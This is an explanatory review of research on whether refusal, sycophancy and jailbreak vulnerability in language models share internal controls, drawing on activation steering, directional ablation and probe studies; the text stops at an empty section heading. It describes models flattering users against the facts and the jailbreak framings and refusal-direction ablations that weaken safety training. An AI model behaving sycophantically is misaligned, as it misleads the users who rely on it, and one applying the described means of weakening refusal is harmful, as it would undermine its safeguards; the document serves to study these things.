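# Whether refusal, sycophancy and jailbreak behaviour can be controlled separately in language models: the evidence from activation steering

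## Refusal, sycophancy, jailbreaks and activation steering

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train these models further to answer questions helpfully and refuse requests that could cause harm. This training is imperfect. Models often agree with their users, or flatter them, more than the facts justify, which researchers call sycophancy. Users can also often get answers that a model would otherwise refuse to give by using a kind of prompt called a jailbreak.

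Developers would like to adjust refusal, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks separately, but it is not obvious that they can. These behaviours might depend on separate mechanisms inside the model, or on a shared tendency to go along with the user, in which case changing one would change the others. Much of the evidence comes from activation steering, in which researchers alter a model's internal activations as it runs, without changing its weights, and observe the effect on its answers.

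### The three behaviours

Refusal means that the model declines to do what the user asks. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) includes a test question about how to plagiarise an essay without detection. The refusing answer begins "I cannot support acts of plagiarism", while the complying answer offers tips on rewording. Direct refusal means that the model turns down a harmful request made without pressure or disguise.

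*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied position even when it conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment. In an example from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), the user mentions liking answer A, then asks what 2 + 2 is, with 5 as option A and 4 as option B, and a sycophantic model picks A. In everyday use the word also covers flattery, but whether agreement and praise are the same behaviour is a separate question.

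*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a harmful request wrapped in a framing, such as roleplay or a hypothetical scenario, to get past the model's refusal training. For example, if a model refuses a direct request for plagiarism tips but gives the same tips when the user asks for them in a story about a cheating student, the story request is a jailbreak for that model.

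Refusal and sycophancy are model behaviours, whereas a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, measures this effect in two steps. Testers first send an unmodified hazardous request and record whether the answer breaks the safety standard. They then send a transformed version of the same request and measure how much the model's safety degrades. If the model answers the unmodified request, the failure is weak refusal rather than a jailbreak.

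Researchers can therefore try to increase or decrease refusal or sycophancy by steering a model, but jailbreaking is not a model behaviour they can steer in the same sense. They can only change how often jailbreaks work. They usually measure this with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. Papers often report this rate for plain requests as well as disguised ones, so a rise can mean weaker direct refusal, weaker resistance to jailbreaks, or both.

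### Why one might expect a link

The way language models are trained gives a reason to suspect that refusal and sycophancy are linked. After a model has learned from general text, developers fine-tune it on sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then, usually, on comparisons in which people or other models have marked the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for this last stage. Most of this training rewards doing what the user wants, while refusal training teaches exceptions. If a model learned a general tendency to please users, and refusal worked by restraining it, then strengthening that tendency would increase flattery and also weaken refusal.

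The first half of this story has some support. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one widely used set of comparisons, matching a user's views is among the features that best predict which answer people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes how a model trained on such data could learn the rule that agreement is good. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that preferred answers are only somewhat more validating on average, that ties are common, and that the largest margins often occur where agreement is appropriate.

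Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Stronger models that had gone through preference training also wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so human preferences may have influenced that stage indirectly. Still, the result weakens any account in which one late stage of training makes models both more sycophantic and less likely to refuse.

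Irpan and colleagues group sycophancy and jailbreaks for a different reason. In both, the model responds correctly to a direct question but wrongly when the prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion or a jailbreak's framing. Training models to respond to the prompt with the cue as they had without it reduced both problems. The two failures are similar in this way, but that doesn't show that they have the same internal cause. Indeed, of the two training methods compared, one matched the other on sycophancy but did worse on jailbreaks.

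Jailbreaks also work in different ways. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) repeats a common distinction between attacks that exploit the conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, and attacks that put a request in a form that safety training barely covered, such as an encoding. A model's eagerness to please could plausibly help the first kind succeed, but it is hard to see how it would affect the second.

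Even a highly sycophantic model has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse one. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) therefore treats resisting flattery and recognising harm as different demands. A model may correct a user's arithmetic and still fail to recognise that a request is harmful.

### Why developers need to know

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that it called "overly flattering or agreeable" (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the shift to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model more sycophantic. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no deployment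 test tracked sycophancy.

Developers now train models against sycophancy. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic has since built artificial relationship scenarios, based on the ways users push back, to train a newer model not to behave this way.

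Anyone who makes a model less accommodating needs to know how the change affects refusal. Wang and colleagues started from the hopeful possibility that such a model would also refuse harmful requests more reliably, including kinds that its safety training never covered. The change could also make the model refuse harmless questions. Or it might not affect refusal at all, and the developer would have to train and test refusal separately. Developers also need the answer to decide which tests to rerun after changing a model's tone.

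### How activation steering works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer of the model computes a result from these lists and adds it back to them. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation. Because the layers update this list by addition, a researcher can change it the same way, by adding other numbers to it.

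Irpan and colleagues showed that a model's behaviour depends on its activations. They ran Google's small Gemma 2 2B model on questions without the user's opinion and saved the activations. Then they ran it on the same questions with a misleading opinion included, overwriting the prompt's activations with the saved ones. The model avoided the sycophantic answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the overwriting. Overwriting the activations at a single layer gave 65%.

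Steering is less drastic and needs only one fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, which researchers usually get from paired examples. In the method of Panickssery and colleagues, each pair is the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end. One letter stands for the behaviour, such as agreeing with the opinion the user has just expressed, and the other for its opposite. The researchers run the model on both versions and record the activation at the answer letter. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains that this last position is informative because the model's attention mechanism lets it draw on all the text before it.

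They then subtract and average:

v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

This is the difference in means. The subtraction cancels whatever the two versions of a question share, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the influence of any one question's peculiarities. But if the sycophantic answer were usually option A, the vector would partly encode a tendency to choose option A, so Yang and colleagues made A the sycophantic answer in exactly half of their 450 items.

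Pairs are not strictly necessary. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues took the same kind of difference between a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones to obtain what researchers call the refusal direction. When they added it to a Gemma model's activations, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

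To steer, the researcher adds the vector to the activations as the model runs:

h' = h + m·v

Here h is the original activation, h' is the new one, and m is a multiplier. A positive m should produce more of the behaviour and a negative m should produce less, while m = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

That leaves the choice of layer and strength. Researchers usually choose the layer by trying every one. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version. When they added the layer 13 vector at other layers, the effect dropped steeply from around layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the relevant information by then.

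Steering strength is a compromise because a large multiplier degrades the text. Yang and colleagues therefore discarded any setting at which the model's probability of giving either valid answer fell below half its normal value. They also tested their sycophancy vectors on 20 open-ended prompts that expressed plausible but mistaken beliefs, with another model scoring the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. In SmolLM3, strong positive steering raised the score from 23.0 to 49.5, and strong negative steering lowered it to 16.8. In OLMo 3, negative steering lowered the score from 27.2 to 16.2, but positive steering barely changed it (28.0), which suggests that a vector can separate two sets of activations well and still may not control the model's behaviour reliably.

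*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the method adds the same amount whether the behaviour is absent from the current context or already strong, so a given multiplier m can produce quite different behaviour from one prompt to the next. Multipliers are also not comparable between papers, because research groups scale their vectors differently.

Directional ablation removes something instead of adding it. Take a direction r of length 1. The dot product v·r, which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and sums the results, gives the extent of v along r. Subtracting that much of r leaves a vector with no component along r at all:

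v − (v·r)r

Researchers use this formula in two ways that are easy to confuse. Arditi and colleagues applied it to the activations at every layer and token, so that the model could no longer represent the direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, applied it to the steering vector before adding it. This stops the steering vector from directly changing the activations along r, but doesn't remove the model's own activity along r.

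### An example in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. The first entry measures position along the refusal direction, so r = (1, 0), and we assume that a higher second entry makes the model more agreeable.

Take two pairs of examples. With sycophantic answers the activations are (1, 5) and (3, 7), which average (2, 6). With independent answers they are (4, 2) and (6, 2), which average (5, 2). The sycophancy vector is the difference:

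v = (2, 6) − (5, 2) = (−3, 4)

The vector v points towards agreement, as intended, but also away from refusal. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to −1 for opposite directions. Since v has length 5, r has length 1 and v·r = −3, their cosine similarity is −3/5, or −0.6.

Suppose a harmful request produces the activation h = (6, 1). Steering with m = 1 gives (6, 1) + (−3, 4) = (3, 5). This increases agreement, as intended, but also halves the refusal component from 6 to 3. Steering with m = −1 gives (9, −3), which reduces agreement and increases the refusal component to 9.

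Ablating r from the steering vector gives (−3, 4) − (−3)(1, 0) = (0, 4). Adding this to h gives (6, 5), so agreement rises by the same amount and the refusal component stays at 6. Ablating r from the activation itself would instead turn (6, 1) into (0, 1), erasing the refusal component.

In a real model, the guarantee holds only at the layer where the researcher intervenes. Later layers may reintroduce a component along r, as Li and colleagues note. The calculation also assumes that r captures all of refusal.

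### Steering sycophancy and refusal in Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which became a standard way of making steering vectors. (Later papers often cite the work as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), after its conference version.) They built vectors for seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, including one for sycophancy from 1,000 question pairs and one for refusal from 408. In their example for the sycophancy vector, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. The model calls this a great idea when the vector is added and explains why the diet is unhealthy when it is subtracted.

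The averages show a less clear pattern than the example. These results are for the 7-billion-parameter model, on 50 test questions per behaviour. The multiple-choice figures are the average probability the model gives to the answer that shows the behaviour, and the free-text figures are GPT-4's scores out of 10.

| Vector and test | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, multiple choice | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
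| Sycophancy, free text | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal, multiple choice | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Refusal, free text | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

The refusal vector strongly shifted multiple-choice answers in both directions but had no effect on free text. The sycophancy vector shifted free text in both directions, although sycophancy there was very low without steering. In multiple choice, even the positive multiplier slightly lowered sycophancy. The same happened in the 13-billion-parameter model, where sycophancy fell from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with m = +1. These figures do not fully support the paper's claim of consistent control over all seven behaviours.

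Panickssery and colleagues did not report whether the sycophancy vector changed refusal or whether the refusal vector changed sycophancy, and this gap matters more for the relation between the behaviours. They scored each vector on its own behaviour and on a test of general knowledge, where subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of a correct answer from 0.63 to 0.58. They also tested the sycophancy vector on truthfulness and found small effects in the expected direction. Finding a separate vector for each behaviour does not prove that the vectors have separate effects, as the two-dimensional example shows. Later researchers, including Li and colleagues, have tested what else such vectors change.

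## What independent control means and how it is measured

The claim that researchers can control sycophancy and refusal independently can mean at least three things:

- Some intervention changes sycophancy and leaves refusal nearly the same.
- The usual intervention on sycophancy, a difference-in-means vector, leaves refusal nearly the same.
- The model produces sycophancy and refusal by different means.

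If the usual steering vector leaves refusal unchanged, then at least one intervention does. But some other intervention may leave refusal unchanged even if the usual vector doesn't. Neither result establishes how the model produces the two behaviours.

Which claim matters depends on the use. Developers who can design their own intervention need only find one that works. Those who use a ready-made sycophancy vector need that vector to be selective. Predicting the effects of further training, or of a new kind of prompt, requires knowing about the mechanisms, because those changes are not made through a researcher's vector.

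### Selective control without separate mechanisms

In the two-dimensional example above, the ordinary sycophancy vector (−3, 4) halved the refusal component, while the corrected vector (0, 4) left it unchanged. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found a similar difference in real models. They steered towards traits such as power-seeking and averaged the attack success rate over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak. In Qwen2.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba, the ordinary vectors raised the average from 9.0% to 26.8%. Removing the refusal direction from the vectors lowered it only to 18.8%. Li and Kasneci then used an optimisation procedure to find a better direction to remove, which lowered the rate to 7.5% while the vectors kept about 88% of their intended effect. A selective intervention therefore existed, although neither the ordinary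 vectors nor those with the refusal direction removed were selective.

An intervention can also be selective where there are no separate mechanisms. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of brain research to a simulated chip from an early Atari games console. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two games. But a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is not dedicated to that game, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, which the games use differently.

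The same could happen in a language model if a researcher intervenes after a shared cause has already affected both behaviours. For example, a single internal quantity, eagerness to please, might raise agreement and lower refusal. The researcher could still increase agreement alone by intervening at a late layer, after the model has computed both. But a prompt or training that increased the eagerness would change both behaviours.

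A side effect of one vector is weak evidence that two behaviours share a control point. The vector (−3, 4) lowered refusal because the sycophantic examples happened to differ from the independent ones in both entries. It would have done so even if the model computed the two entries entirely separately.

### Comparing directions

Cosine similarity is the cheapest measure, since it needs only the two vectors and no new answers from the model. Together with the length of the added vector, it determines how far steering moves an activation along the refusal direction:

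change in refusal component = length of added vector × cosine similarity with the refusal direction

Adding a vector of length 10 whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.3 changes the refusal component by 10 × (−0.3) = −3. At length 2, the change is only −0.6. Whether a change of −3 matters depends on the request's original component. If the model refuses whenever the component exceeds 5, it still refuses a request that drops from 20 to 17, but no longer refuses one that drops from 6 to 3.

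In a space with many dimensions, almost all pairs of random directions are very close to a right angle. Their typical cosine is about 1/√n in n dimensions, or 0.014 for the 5,120 entries of an activation in Qwen2.5 14B. Real activations are not spread evenly over all those dimensions, so accidental overlaps can be larger than this, but a cosine of −0.3 would still be considerable, even though the corresponding angle of 107 degrees is not far from a right angle.

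Cosine similarity can predict behaviour well. Li and colleagues compared steering vectors for various traits and found that, in five of six models, vectors with lower cosine similarity to the refusal direction raised the attack success rate more under one type of jailbreak (correlations of −0.92 to −0.95). They found no such relation in the smallest model, so researchers need to test whether cosine similarity predicts behaviour in each new model.

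Even a cosine of exactly zero does not guarantee independence, because later layers can turn a change in agreement into a change in refusal. In the earlier example, the activation was (6, 1) and the corrected vector was (0, 4), which is at a right angle to the refusal direction. Suppose the next layer lowers the refusal component by the amount that agreement exceeds 4. Without steering, agreement is only 1, so refusal stays at 6. Adding the vector changes the activation to (6, 5), and the next layer lowers refusal to 5. At double strength, the activation becomes (6, 9) and refusal drops to 1.

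A linear layer could also mix the two entries, but the effect would be the same for every prompt, so a researcher could cancel it with one fixed correction. Real layers are nonlinear. In the example, doubling the steering strength made the loss of refusal five times as large, and a prompt that started with higher agreement would have lost more refusal from the same steering.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of interaction in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They searched for a new direction that controls refusal and is at a right angle to the usual refusal direction. When they ablated either direction, the other became weaker in the activations of later layers. They proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, under which ablating either direction must leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every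 layer. They found directions that came close to meeting this standard, and ablating these also reduced refusal. Two directions can therefore be independent of each other and still control the same behaviour, so researchers still need to measure what the model does.

### Transfer from one behaviour to another

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for example to tell sycophantic answers from independent ones. To test transfer, they train the probe on one behaviour and try it on another. The usual score is the probability that the probe ranks a random example of the behaviour above a random counterexample, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

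*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) used this test to compare giving in to a user's false claim with giving in to a user's opinion. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, a probe for factual sycophancy scored 0.98 on factual cases and 0.91 on opinion cases. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding scores were 0.91 and 0.61.

When a probe transfers well between two behaviours, one direction separates the examples of both, but the model may not use that direction to produce either. A probe can respond to any difference between the two sets of examples, such as conversation length, which Baez and colleagues balanced for this reason. Poor transfer is also ambiguous, because the two datasets may differ in topic or wording as well as in the behaviour.

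Steering one behaviour with another's vector gives stronger evidence than the cosine between the vectors, because it tests the effect on the model's behaviour directly. In Llama, the vectors for the two kinds of sycophancy were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.11. Yet steering each kind with the other's vector still shifted its rate by 11 or 19 percentage points over the range of strengths, compared with 22 and 59 points for the matching vectors. That is more transfer than one would expect from the cosine alone.

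### Double dissociation

Even if a sycophancy vector changes sycophancy and not refusal, the two behaviours could still share one control if refusal takes stronger steering to change. For example, if sycophancy changes at a steering strength of 1 and refusal only at 3, then steering at a strength of 2 changes sycophancy alone.

Researchers who study brain injuries face the same difficulty. A patient who has lost a hard skill and kept an easy one may just have a generally weakened brain. The researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs the first skill but not the second, and another injury does the reverse. In the standard example, patients with damage to Broca's area have trouble producing speech, while patients with damage to Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it.

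Baez and colleagues applied this standard to sycophancy. For sycophancy and refusal, it requires one intervention that changes sycophancy but not refusal, and another that does the reverse. The shared control with two thresholds fails this standard because any intervention strong enough to change refusal would also change sycophancy.

A double dissociation is good evidence for selective control, because it consists of two examples of selective control, but it is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* recounts a long dispute among neuropsychologists over whether inferring separate mechanisms depends on assuming that the mind consists of self-contained modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that artificial networks without clearly separable parts can produce double dissociations. The Atari chip illustrates the problem. Removing one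 transistor can stop only Donkey Kong and removing another can stop only Space Invaders, although neither transistor performs a function specific to one game.

### Measuring the size of side effects

Interventions rarely leave other behaviours perfectly unchanged, so researchers need to decide how large a side effect is too large. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compare it with the intended effect. Their selectivity ratio, with all changes in percentage points and without their signs, is:

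selectivity = target change ÷ max(1, largest side effect)

If steering changes the target by 12 points and two other behaviours by −3 and +1, the ratio is 12/3 = 4. If it changes the target by 2 points and nothing else by more than 0.1, the ratio is 2/1 = 2, because the denominator has a floor of one point. Without the floor, the ratio would be 20, even though steering had almost no effect. Vennemeyer and colleagues count a layer as selective if steering there changes the target by at least 3 points and the ratio is at least 3.

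The ratio can be high even when the side effect is substantial. In one experiment, steering Llama 3.1 8B towards sycophantic praise changed praise by 38.75 points on average across layers and the most affected other behaviour by 7.89. The ratio of these averages is nearly 5, but a developer might well object to an unintended change of about eight points in another behaviour.

Starting rates also matter, because a behaviour at 0% cannot fall and a behaviour at its maximum cannot rise. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement, in which the model endorses a false claim although it can give the right answer, with genuine agreement, in which the claim is true. Their main test used easy questions, on which the unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims and nearly always agreed with true ones. When they steered sycophantic agreement up or genuine agreement down, the other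 behaviour barely changed.

A single control for all agreement could also produce this apparent double dissociation. Turning it up would increase only agreement with false claims, because agreement with true claims could not rise further, and turning it down would reduce only agreement with true claims, because agreement with false claims could not fall further. A second test used harder questions, on which the model agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time before steering, so sycophantic agreement could rise or fall. The ratios in this test were 4.5 for the sycophantic vector and 2.9 for the genuine one. The second ratio is just below the threshold of 3 that the same researchers set for a selective layer.

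Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, summarise side effects across many tests at once. They define entanglement as the root mean square of the changes on all tests outside the area that they steer:

entanglement = √(average of the squared changes)

Changes of 3, 0 and −4 points on three tests have a root mean square of √((9 + 0 + 16)/3) = √8.33, or about 2.9. Their plain average is about −0.3, because the gain and the loss nearly cancel. Squaring prevents this, but it also counts an improvement as much as an equal deterioration, so the result is suitable for measuring how precisely a method works but not how much harm it does.

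Entanglement also depends on which tests the researchers include. The framework has 17 datasets, including one for harmfulness and one for sycophancy. If steering on harmfulness changed the sycophancy score by 12 points and left the other 15 scores unchanged, the entanglement would be √(144/16) = 3. The selectivity ratio uses the largest side effect, so it would reflect the full 12 points. The individual changes are therefore more informative than the combined score about how two particular behaviours are related.

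Siu and colleagues steered models on harmfulness, hallucination and bias, and measured sycophancy only as a side effect. This tests whether making a model answer harmful requests also makes it more sycophantic. A double dissociation would also require steering on sycophancy and measuring harmfulness, which they did not do.

### Refusal and jailbreak success

A jailbreak score can depend entirely on how often the model refuses. Suppose testers send a model 100 disguised harmful requests and it refuses 70. If they count every response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, the attack success rate is 30%. If steering raises refusals to 80, the rate must fall to 20%, so reporting that steering changed both refusal and jailbreak success would report the same result twice.

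*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) scores refusal and harmfulness separately. The compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts to which the model responds without a typical refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry". The harm score depends on what the answer contains and comes from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content. If a model responds to 30 of 100 harmful prompts without refusing, perhaps only 18 of those answers contain anything harmful, while the others miss the point or make no sense. The attack success rate is then 18%, and it can change while the number of refusals stays the same. This difference matters particularly for steering, which can garble a model's text. Li and colleagues had their judge put incomprehensible answers in a separate category, so that they counted neither as safe nor as successful attacks.

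Judging the content makes measured jailbreak success depend less on the refusal rate, but it still depends on it. An outright refusal can't count as a successful jailbreak, so the success rate in this example can't exceed 30%. Anything that makes the model refuse more disguised requests will tend to lower jailbreak success under either score.

Researchers don't yet know whether refusing plain harmful requests and refusing disguised ones depend on the same control. Testers measure the two on different prompts, so the definitions don't settle the question. Goyal and Daumé III steered Llama 3.1 8B to refuse fewer harmless requests, then checked its safety on a scale where 1 is best. With a difference-in-means vector, safety on plain harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. On harmful requests with jailbreak text in front, safety fell from 0.55 to 0.27.

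A single control with a threshold could make a model answer disguised harmful requests while still refusing plain ones, so this result alone does not show that direct refusal and resistance to jailbreaks are separate. Suppose the model refuses whenever the refusal component exceeds 4, and the component is 8 for a plain harmful request and 5 for the same request in disguise. Steering by −2 lowers these values to 6 and 3, so the model still refuses the plain request but answers the disguised one. To rule out a single control, researchers would need an intervention that weakens direct refusal but leaves the refusal of disguised requests intact.

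## Three views on whether the behaviours share a control point

Views on how refusal, sycophancy and jailbreaks are related fall roughly into three groups. The first is that a single control inside the model governs all three behaviours. The second is that each behaviour has its own control. The third is that the controls partly overlap, to an extent that depends on the model, the steering vector and the situation.

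Few researchers hold any of these views in pure form. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal but made no such claim about sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues treat sycophancy and jailbreaks as failures of the same general kind, yet call sycophancy "different from jailbreaking". Wang, Zou and Wu provide material for all three views. The fullest argument for each view therefore combines premises from several papers, and the researchers who wrote them might not accept its conclusion.

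### A shared control

The argument for a shared control has three premises:

1. A low-dimensional setting in the model's activations, meaning one that a few numbers can describe, determines whether the model complies or refuses.
2. Whatever makes a model more sycophantic also moves this setting towards complying.
3. Jailbreaks succeed by moving the same setting towards complying.

If all three are true, steering a model towards sycophancy should weaken its refusals and make jailbreaks more successful. Reducing sycophancy should strengthen refusal.

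The evidence for the first premise is good, at least for harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, also found that one dimension is enough to steer this kind of refusal, although several different directions work about equally well. The argument doesn't require the setting to be one direction, as long as sycophancy and jailbreaks both change it.

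For the third premise, *JailbreakLens* (2024) compared how attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, respond to jailbreak prompts and to plain harmful requests. Every jailbreak method it tested weakened heads that signal refusal and strengthened heads that signal compliance, though by different amounts. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) cites a related result by Ball and colleagues, who extracted a vector from one class of jailbreaks and found that it also reduced the success of other classes. This suggests that the classes work in partly similar ways.

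The second premise, the only one that concerns sycophancy, is the least secure. It is appealing because flattering a user and answering a harmful request both give the user what they want. Wang, Zou and Wu hypothesise that some harmful compliance comes from excessive accommodation, and not only from gaps in refusal training. They point out that testing this would require a separate measure of whether the model recognises the harm, because a model that fails to recognise it isn't giving in to the user.

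Steering experiments also provide some evidence. Li and colleagues found that sycophancy vectors point partly away from the refusal direction and generally make jailbreaks more successful. Conversely, Siu and colleagues found that suppressing refusal makes models more sycophantic. A shared control would explain both results, but so would two controls whose directions happen to overlap.

Another way to distinguish these explanations is to test whether a sycophancy vector's side effect on refusal can be removed without losing its effect on sycophancy. This would be impossible if a single direction c controlled both behaviours, because an accurate sycophancy vector would be a multiple of c, such as −3c, and removing its component along c would leave −3c − (−3c) = 0. Li and Kasneci removed most of the side effect while keeping most of the intended effect, but they did so for traits such as power-seeking,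 so their result does not settle the question for sycophancy.

### Separate controls

A user who gets a sum wrong has asked for nothing harmful, and a request for help with stalking someone may contain no factual error. The argument for separate controls begins with this difference:

1. The behaviours depend on different questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the user is right, and whether to flatter the user.
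2. The answers vary independently from prompt to prompt, so a model that behaves well in all these situations has to work them out separately.
3. Models also keep the answers separate when producing a response.

On this view, researchers should be able to change sycophancy without affecting refusal, and refusal without affecting sycophancy (a double dissociation). Any side effects would come from imperfect steering vectors, and choosing better examples to build the vectors would remove those effects. Making a model less sycophantic would not make it harder to jailbreak, because jailbreaks would work by hiding the harm in a request or interfering with refusal rather than by making the model eager to please.

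Vennemeyer and colleagues give the reasoning behind this prediction for different kinds of sycophancy. If one mechanism produced them all, changing one direction should affect them all, whereas if the mechanisms were separate, steering should affect only the kind it targets. They were able to steer sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise largely separately, and concluded that behaviours with the same label don't necessarily share a mechanism. They did not study refusal, but one could argue that it is less like agreement or praise than those two are like each other, so it should be at least as easy to separate from them.

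Behaviours that seem unrelated can have related directions in a model, which weakens that extension. Li and colleagues found that steering models towards coordinating with other AI systems made jailbreaks less successful. They concluded that a vector's effect on safety depends on its geometry, not on the meaning of the trait.

*HARC* (2026) reports that harmfulness and refusal are separable in a model's activations, so a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) looked for the connections inside Qwen2.5 7B that produce the activity along a steering direction. For refusal, 699 of 260,956 candidate connections restored almost all of this activity after the researchers had removed it. For sycophancy, they found no small connected set that both restored enough of the activity to meet their standard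 and strongly affected the answers. This suggests that sycophancy depends on a broader computation than refusal. But the two computations could still overlap, so the difference in size does not show that they are separate.

The main difficulty is the step from the second premise to the third. A model might represent harm and truth separately and still have one shared control that overrides both when the user wants something else. In sycophantic agreement, for instance, the model has the right answer but doesn't give it.

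### Partial overlap

The argument for partial overlap is that both of the other views generalise too far:

1. The controls for the behaviours overlap, but not completely.
2. The size of the overlap differs between models, and each way of making a steering vector picks up a different part of it.
3. The same overlap affects the answers to some prompts more than others.

If so, the question of whether sycophancy and refusal share a control has no general answer. The same test should give different results on different models, and the link between the two behaviours should be stronger when the user applies social pressure.

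Some feature directions must overlap if a model represents more features than its space has dimensions, because a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. This arrangement is called superposition. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible explanation for the side effects of steering, but stress that they have not established it. Superposition also does not explain why refusal and sycophancy in particular should overlap, since random directions in a large space barely overlap.

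Other results also suggest that the overlap varies. Baez and colleagues found that two kinds of sycophancy are much more closely related in Gemma than in Llama. Siu and colleagues found that side effects depend on the combination of model, steering method and target behaviour. For example, they used vectors from two methods to steer Llama 3.1 8B to make fewer unsupported factual claims. One vector also made the model contradict supplied text less often, while the other made it do so more often.

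Whether a behaviour appears to have a control point can depend on the intervention. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that adding the directions for several kinds of sycophancy to a neutral run reproduced most of the corresponding behaviour, but removing the same directions from a sycophantic run changed behaviour by less than 7%. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no usable linear direction for giving in when a user pushes back. It also cites Genadi and colleagues, who could detect sycophancy throughout the model but steer it only through a few attention heads in the middle layers.

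Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that one dimension was enough to capture refusals that come from safety training, but even five could not reliably capture refusal in general contexts. HARC describes three jailbreaks that each affect the model's harmfulness and refusal signals differently. Wang, Zou and Wu found that less sycophantic models did not consistently refuse plain harmful requests more often, but some refused more often when the user added praise or expressed disappointment.

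Wang, Zou and Wu explain why pressure might matter. A plain harmful request leaves the user's expectations largely unstated, while praise or disappointment makes pleasing the user part of the request. A simple formula illustrates the idea:

refusal score = harm − (eagerness to please × pressure)

Suppose a model refuses whenever the score exceeds 3, and a request has a harm value of 6. Without pressure, the score is 6 and the model refuses, however eager to please it is. With a pressure of 1, a model with an eagerness of 4 scores 2 and complies, while a model with an eagerness of 1 scores 5 and refuses. Reducing eagerness from 4 to 1 therefore restores refusal under pressure without changing the response to the same request made without pressure.

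A fully shared control could produce the same pattern if the model already refused nearly every plain request.

The partial-overlap view is also hard to refute, since almost any mixture of results is compatible with it. It becomes useful only if researchers can predict when the overlap will be large. The correlation Li and colleagues found between cosine similarity and jailbreak success is a step toward such predictions.

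### A training experiment that divides the views

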